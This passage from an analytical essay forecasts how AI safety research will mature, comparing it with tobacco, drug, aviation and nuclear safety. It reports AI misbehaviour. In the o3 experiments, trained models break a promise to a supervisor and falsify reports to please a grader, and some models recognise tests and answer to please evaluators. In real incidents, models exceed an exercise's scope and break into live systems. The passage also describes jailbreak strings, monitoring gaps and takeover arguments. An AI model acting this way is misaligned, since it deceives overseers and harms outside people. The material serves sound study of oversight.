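The field grew large despite this. By 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General could draw on more than 7,000 articles about smoking and disease. The harm was that the public and governments took longer to act on the findings. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* attributes significant delays in addressing the harm of tobacco to the industry's disinformation. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows how fast governments would have acted without the disinformation.

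*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* shows how a company could steer research without faking any data. The 16 Cities Study measured exposure to secondhand smoke, and its designers wanted it to help prevent limits on smoking at work. They combined measurements from workplaces that restricted smoking and workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The same data, presented differently, showed significant exposure at work. The study's publications never clearly disclosed how much R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company, had done to design and run it.

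The same pattern appears in research on e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. Some of this gap could come from the two groups of studies addressing different questions, but funders can also steer research by choosing its questions.

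It took until 1998 for a legal settlement to dissolve three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to Hill's committee, and until 2006 for a court to bar American tobacco companies from rebuilding them. The journal *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* refuses papers by tobacco company employees. *Tobacco Control Continues to Work as Smoking Prevalence Declines* calls for it to refuse papers by people with industry funding too, because companies also work through consultants.

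### How much AI safety research depends on companies?

Buying access to a closed AI model gives a researcher much less than buying a router. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and it can change the model or close the researcher's account.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the effect on universities. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. In 2025, training one of the most capable models took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, and that other work can feel less relevant. They may somewhat overestimate the need to join, since some company employees say they have little more access than academics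 do.

Staff at the leading AI companies still write only a small share of the conference papers. Between 2019 and 2026, Google DeepMind staff were authors on 107 of the safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, since some may have authors from more than one of these companies, or about 10% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text the counting team could read. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, so its staff more often joined projects run by others.

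If the conferences copied the nicotine journal and banned employees of these three companies, they would lose roughly a tenth of these papers. A ban on all company employees would exclude more. Either ban might remove much of the research on the newest models. The count covers where authors work, but not which models they used or who supplied them.

Much of what outsiders can do depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Interpretability is the largest topic among safety papers, and most of its methods need the weights. Once researchers have downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw their copy, and they can read its internal activity, retrain it to misbehave, or give a critic exactly the same model to test.

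Findings on open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to compute odd-looking strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Many of the same strings also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers didn't have, but they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders can therefore use open models to help find weaknesses in a closed model, but not to show that it is safe.

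Open weights also don't usually come with the training data, the developer's internal tests or the money to run a large experiment. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, explains why these matter. A model could do serious damage inside a company long before its release, and the risk also depends heavily on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider who gets only the finished model can't check for such damage or examine those procedures. This may be one reason so few of the safety papers Silva counted audit a system.

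Researchers inside the companies have better access but less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher also described a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

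These are anonymous accounts of one company, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do resemble the early stage of what happened in tobacco research, where the choice of project mattered as much as the result. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies openly warn of catastrophic risks. Transformer argues that they use these warnings to present themselves as the responsible developers who must build advanced AI first. If so, company research could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of the company's own models, and a reader couldn't correct for this bias by assuming that every finding errs in the same direction.

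### The access agreements of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked under very different terms in two 2026 exercises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post.

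In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

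Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

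OpenAI agreed terms in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
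|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed models, training records and monitoring | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can have removed | Material in categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
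| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

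Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

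The scope of the Apollo pilot was already in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models would act against their users. Because Apollo has the right to complain in public, readers at least know how little it could see, but complaining doesn't get it any more access.

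Some critics think better terms would not be enough. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Accountants may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and some METR staff might have to step aside under the same standard. METR also says AI companies have given it model access and tokens (free use of their models) for its research.

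The objection that companies can revoke access seems right, and no redaction clause can fix that problem. The objection about bias is harder to judge. METR disclosed the personal ties itself, and in October it published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, but one critical review doesn't show that METR would publish a finding serious enough to stop a product launch.

### Does any law compel access?

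The EU's AI Act grants the powers closest to the FDA's. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

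Both laws give power to the state, so a university group that wants to check a company's claim can't invoke either and has to hope that officials investigate. The United States has no federal law that compels access. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and describe how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

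### Which kind of dependence matters for a forecast?

Of the four tests for a structural feature, dependence on companies does worst on the evidence that it slows growth. It plausibly could, since people may avoid a field if they can't study its most important objects. But security research grew through two decades of legal threats, and the literature on smoking grew while the industry worked against it. AI safety's output has also risen quickly, although most of the best models were closed. All these fields survived, and researchers may have abandoned others for lack of access. Still, a forecaster has little reason to expect fewer people or papers just because companies control the best models.

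The evidence is stronger that relying on companies for access makes a field less independent, and therefore less mature. The antidepressant trials and the e-cigarette studies both allow comparisons within a single subject, which are more convincing than comparisons between whole fields. In both, the findings that reached the public were very different when companies could influence what was published. Regulators who can't see the rest of the evidence have good reason to wait before relying on such findings.

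A forecaster can usually judge in advance how much outsiders depend on companies for access by reading contracts and laws, unless the companies' influence is hidden. The public learned how much tobacco companies had steered research mainly from internal documents that whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed decades later.

How much outside AI safety researchers depend on companies for access varies with the question they are studying. They can study the inner workings of an open-weight model about as freely as a security researcher can study a router, but they depend almost entirely on the developer to find out whether an unreleased model misbehaved in training.

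It therefore makes sense to ask, more narrowly, whether a company in each field could refuse or end access without losing much. A router maker couldn't take back the routers it had sold, and a drug company that withheld its trials lost the right to sell the drug. Where the new European and Chinese powers don't apply, an AI company that ends an evaluation mainly loses some public trust. So for findings about unreleased models, drug safety before 1938 is a closer match than drug safety today. Even if the EU's powers turn out to work like the 1938 law, the history of drug trials gives little reason to expect that independent researchers will soon see what the regulators see.

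## Does it matter how fast a field learns from tests?

A researcher with full access to a model can still learn only as fast as tests produce reliable results. The economist Richard Nelson (2002) argues in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that differences in testing explain much of why some kinds of know-how have advanced faster than others. Computing and parts of medicine have improved greatly, but Nelson doubts that people have become much better at teaching children or managing companies.

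Money explains only part of the gap. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But anyone who found a much better treatment for breast cancer would earn a great deal, and Nelson still contrasted it with Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, for which doctors had found cures.

In fast-moving fields, researchers do much of their experimenting "off-line", Nelson's term for away from real use. Aircraft designers test wing shapes in wind tunnels, and chemical engineers run a new process in a small pilot plant before building a full-size one. They can do this only if they can isolate the technology from its surroundings and vary it under control. The results also have to be a good guide to how the technology will perform in real use, and other people have to be able to repeat the work and build on it. Nelson thinks that even then, only real use can show whether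 a new design is better than the old one.

Teaching meets these conditions poorly. How a child learns depends on the teacher, the other children and life at home, so researchers can't isolate the effect of a teaching method. Its lasting effects may also take years to appear. Other schools have repeatedly struggled to reproduce methods that seemed to work in an experimental school, partly because nobody could describe exactly what the original teachers had done.

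Lime juice, by contrast, prevented scurvy at sea long before anyone knew about vitamins. That finding carried over from one ship to the next because lime juice is a well-defined substance and is hard to take incorrectly. Medicine also learns slowly in some areas, such as obesity, where doctors can't separate the effect of a treatment from everything else in a patient's life.

In an earlier paper, Nelson and Edward Wolff found that technology advances faster in industries that draw on stronger sciences. Nelson suspects that a strong science tends to develop around a technology that people can already experiment on easily. He calls his essay a very preliminary exploration, and he did not test the idea on a systematic sample of fields.

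The sociologist Randall Collins gives a similar explanation for agreement among scientists in *Why the social sciences won't become high-consensus, rapid-discovery science* (1994). He argues that since about 1600, natural scientists have had equipment, such as telescopes and microscopes, that they could keep modifying to produce new phenomena. They stop fighting over old results because they gain more by moving on to the next discovery. Social scientists also use experiments and mathematics, but they lack such equipment and keep returning to old disputes. If Collins is right, AI safety researchers don't need to agree on a theory before they can make rapid discoveries, and agreement may come later as a result.

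Nelson later turned his ideas into advice for governments in *Three rules for technological fixes*, a 2008 *Nature* essay written with Daniel Sarewitz. They compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Their first rule is that the technology itself should contain most of what makes the solution work. A vaccine meets this rule because it protects a child in almost any competent clinic, but how well a reading method works depends heavily on who uses it. The second rule is that people should be able to judge success by criteria few would dispute, such as the number of measles cases. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technique that already works.

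RLHF, the training method based on people's ratings, does well on the first and third rules because any developer can copy it and it worked well enough to be worth improving. It does worse on the second, because people can agree that a model has become more polite but not on what would show that a much more capable one is safe. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz call the original rules a broad heuristic, so they give only a rough indication of where progress will be hard.

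### Frequent accidents and rare ones

Airlines learned a lot from crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers made changes without knowing the cause, the planes went back into service in March, and another broke up two weeks later. Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. By the end of June the metal had cracked, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Manufacturers everywhere could use the lesson about metal fatigue.

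Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engineers learned which problems to fix from accident investigations, but better engines, radar and training also contributed to this 39-fold improvement.

Nuclear engineers could not wait for enough meltdowns to learn from, so the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk from a model. It listed the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the two should coincide once in 100,000 years. Overall, the study estimated one core melt in about 20,000 years of operation for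 each reactor.

This multiplication gives the wrong answer if a single event causes both failures. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled many safety systems at once. Rasmussen's team tried to allow for shared causes. But in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

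Nobody could have settled the matter by watching reactors. If each year of operation has a probability p of an accident, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n is about 3/p. The table uses this rule to calculate how much accident-free operation is needed to show that a risk is below a given level.

| | Airlines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to rule out | 1 fatal accident per million flights | 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years |
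| Accident-free operation needed | 3 million flights | 60,000 reactor-years |
| Activity worldwide | About 40 million flights a year | About 420 reactors |
| Time needed | About four weeks | About 140 years |

Small mishaps gave nuclear engineers faster feedback, but they did not always use it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They made the same mistake in March 1979, and about half the core melted.

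Afterwards, the industry set up an institute to share such lessons, and regulators took a new interest in Rasmussen's methods. His team had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, though its probabilities were doubtful. In 1995 the American regulator adopted a policy of using such risk models throughout its work. So a field can mature even when accidents are too rare to learn from, but this one took 20 years to get from its first full study to that policy.

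### Testing a present model

AI safety researchers can run experiments that would be impossible in a school. They can copy a model exactly, change one thing, and give both copies the same task hundreds of times. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used such experiments to study a possible side effect of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even where its developers intended something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it has learned this.

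The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two with invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of computer code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the second set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and measured

gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards its opposite)

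A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds for their main comparisons, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

An earlier version of the method, which gave the model only one party's preference, had failed. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, the results did not show which party that was. The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned from the documents that EU law preferred a certain style, and inferred that the leadership would want it too. Giving the model two parties' conflicting preferences mostly solved the problem, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Education researchers can seldom check a measure against a case where they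 already know the answer.

The team then studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, using 36 altered copies of each snapshot, or 144 in all. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots acted more in the grader's favor, while their handling of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

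| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. But the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

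Each altered copy of a model needs only about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of extra training, which is a small job for a leading AI company. A well-equipped team could plausibly run a round of these experiments in days or weeks. That is much closer to the time needed for a wind tunnel test than for a trial of a teaching method.

### Do the results carry over?

Wind tunnels were at first less reliable than this comparison suggests. Air flows differently around a small model than around a full-size aircraft, so early results could mislead designers. The flow depends on the Reynolds number:

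Re = ρvL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, v its speed, L the size of the object and μ the air's viscosity (its resistance to flow). At the same speed, a one-twentieth scale model has one-twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. In the early 1920s an American government laboratory therefore built a tunnel filled with air at 20 times normal pressure, which made the air about 20 times as dense and cancelled the difference in size.

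AI safety has no equivalent of the Reynolds number, because nobody knows what researchers would have to match for honesty in one model to predict honesty in a much more capable one. Højmark and colleagues also show that some models, unlike a wing, recognise when they are being tested and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to want. That is one reason the team put the grader's preferences into training documents instead of telling the model about them during the test. For the same reason, a good score on an alignment test may be weak evidence of how a model will act when it expects no grader.

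Real incidents can reveal what tests miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

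Companies can also respond quickly to what they learn. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company made in the month after it disclosed three other incidents, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The equivalent in aviation would be a quick investigation and repair.

But an AI incident can stay hidden in the records, while everyone notices when an airliner crashes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed other transcripts in which a model had internet access, including one with a fourth incident that happened in January and was discovered only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A field can't learn from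 an accident until someone knows about it, and outsiders can't search these transcripts themselves.

### Is there only one try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the decisive test of alignment can happen only once, when an AI system first becomes able to take control from people permanently. Developers can correct failures in weaker systems, but might not survive a failure in one this capable. Their methods therefore have to work the first time, even though they will have been tested only on systems that could not have taken control.

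In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare having only one try with launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair once it has left. Engineers sometimes succeed in that position. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly in space on the first attempt, although the failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ruined the mission. Its engineers understood the physics and could reproduce on Earth most of the conditions it would face in space. Having one try is therefore most dangerous when earlier tests are a poor guide to what will happen.

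In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He argued that if risks appear gradually, researchers can study deception or disobedience in models too weak to do much damage, and improve their methods before stronger models arrive.

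Yudkowsky argued that many important problems will not appear in weak systems. A model that would lose a fight for control has a reason to behave well, and that reason disappears once the model is strong enough to win. So the disagreement is about whether failures that would be fatal in a strong system appear in a similar, visible form in weak ones.

The o3 experiments support both sides. Safety researchers had predicted that models would learn to pursue reward, and the team could measure this tendency growing in a model that was far from able to take over, as Christiano's reply requires. But a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it is also the kind that passes tests and then fails when nobody is grading it.

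Each new generation of models gives researchers another chance to see whether their methods carry over. But by the same arithmetic as for reactors, even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 26% per generation, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. This calculation also assumes that every generation is a similar step, whereas Yudkowsky argues that one of them will be different.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months, because AI systems that improve AI research might suddenly produce far more powerful ones. Even if risks grew gradually, this would help researchers much less if several generations of AI systems appeared in the time it takes to study one. Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might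 try to escape human control.

### Would the tests detect a higher risk?

Companies already have to make such judgments about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

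METR's reviewers were less confident in the methods of Anthropic's risk report than in its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

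The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms, because an assessment can be quick and thorough and still teach people very little if it passes most dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that an assessment passes 95% of safe models. If it also passes 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 8.6%. If it passes just 5% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.6%.

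Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with better access may be more confident or less. Either way, the argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities will weaken as models improve. A year earlier, METR also judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because those models could not do enough harm.

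In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had also saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

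### Applying the four tests

The speed at which a field learns from tests mainly affects its maturity and output. Researchers who can try many variations find out sooner which ones work, and outsiders can rely on a method sooner if its results hold in use. Speed has less effect on headcount, since universities employ many education researchers even though their feedback is slow.

The historical evidence that it matters how fast a field learns from tests is better than the evidence that dependence on companies slows growth, but it is still informal. Nelson's comparison of pills with treatments for obesity is useful because both belong to medicine and draw on many of the same sciences. Aviation and nuclear power are also a useful pair, as are the genome project and ITER. However, people chose all these examples after they knew which fields had advanced, and the problems that saw slow progress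 may have been harder. To separate these explanations, someone would need to rate a large sample of fields by the speed and reliability of their tests, without knowing how each field turned out.

A forecaster can judge in advance how long a test will take and what it will cost. It is harder to judge whether the results will hold outside the test, as designers learned from wind tunnels and educators learned from experimental schools. The best guide is probably how well people in the field have predicted what happens outside the laboratory, and AI safety has only a short record of such predictions.

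AI safety researchers learn quickly about the models they have but find out late whether the same results hold for more capable ones, so "learns fast from tests" is too vague to describe the field. Other fields with cheap, fast tests are a reasonable comparison for forecasting how many experiments researchers will publish. Nuclear safety is a better comparison for forecasting when regulators will be able to trust claims about rare or unprecedented disasters.

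AI safety may take longer than the 20 years that nuclear risk models took. Reactors changed slowly and their engineers knew the physics, while AI developers replace their models within months and can't yet explain much of what the models do. AI systems that run experiments could shorten each round of testing, but researchers still couldn't find out whether the results apply to a more capable model until that model exists.

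## Which features of AI safety have no close precedent?

Unlike the features examined so far, three features of AI safety have hardly any parallel in older fields: AI systems now do part of the research, the models that researchers study change within months, and companies and governments largely decide how long the field has. A feature that no past field shared can't define a reference class, because the class would be empty, but it can be a reason to adjust a rate taken from older fields.

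### AI systems that do research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this kind of measurement as a way to show the public how fast AI is moving. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude studied how people and AI did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated them on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working alone). None of the work reached 5. Claude was in effect grading itself. The estimate also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety research.

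Mathematics shows how quickly AI can change what a field achieves. In 2023, leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were solving problems that had been open for decades. In May, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone forecasting from how long such problems had been open would have expected a much longer wait.

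Proofs are unusually easy to check, though, and a correct one stays correct. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a mathematics benchmark, includes unsolved problems chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed solution. An AI system can try thousands of ideas on such a problem without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if experts can reasonably disagree about the answer. Safety research has some crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, and many fuzzy ones. For example, experts can disagree about what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one, and people may be systematically wrong about it.

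The best evidence on well-defined problems comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five AI agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the safety scores and tried again. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

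The contest favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. People had also already built benchmarks for every failure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible because agents seem able to improve a score without much help once somebody has decided what to measure. That decision is much of the difficulty in AI safety.

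Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence from a large amount of AI-written research. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and any one study would pass every safe model and half of the dangerous ones. If the model passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, so that a model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to 33%. Copies of one AI system have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten of their studies may provide little more evidence than one.

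### How much faster would the whole field go?

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. The usual formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If p is 0.8 and k is 10, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If demanding fields need 30 to 40 years to mature, as claimed, the low end would shrink to 8.4 years.

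| Share of work that goes ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole | 30 years become | If that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 23 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 1.8 | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 3.6 | 8.4 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 3 years |
| 95% | 6.9 | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |

The 26% row uses Anthropic's estimate as an illustration, since nobody has measured the share for AI safety. At that share, even infinitely fast AI would save only about eight years. But Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a forecast that holds it at today's level for the next decade will probably be wrong.

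Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing each kind of work in the same proportions. In practice they can do more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running ten experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, allows for this with a standard formula from economics (Cobb-Douglas), in which output rises by

M^β

where M is the increase in code written and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If coding took half their time, their output rose about 2.8-fold. Under strict bottlenecks they would have had no use for more than twice as much code, so the eightfold rise is evidence against applying Amdahl's law too rigidly. Kwa admits that some of the extra code may be wordy or barely useful. Applied to a tenfold speed-up of 80%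 of the work, the same formula makes the whole 6.3 times faster, and 30 years become 4.8.

Computing power has the opposite effect. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and one estimate that Kwa uses puts AI progress in proportion to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power fixed, researchers who work 3.6 times as fast would only double the pace of progress, so 30 years would become 15. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace would require researchers to work about five times as fast, in which case the 3.6-fold speedup would reduce 30 years to about 17. Both estimates are for AI development in general. Limited computing power may slow safety research less because, as Anthropic has pointed out, it usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model.

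A single assumption, that AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, can therefore shorten 30 years to anywhere from about 5 to 17. The work that AI doesn't speed up is also likely to include the judgements that regulators depend on, such as whether a test predicts how a model behaves in use. So I expect automation to speed up the field's output more than its maturation.

### Years, researcher-years or experiments?

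Forecasts based on older fields normally count years, but automation weakens the link between time and work done. Some estimates of how much alignment work remains count researcher-years instead. That measure becomes unreliable when an agent and a person get different amounts done in an hour.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows the difficulty. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The table assumes 40 hours of work per person at $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

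| | Two people | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 800 |
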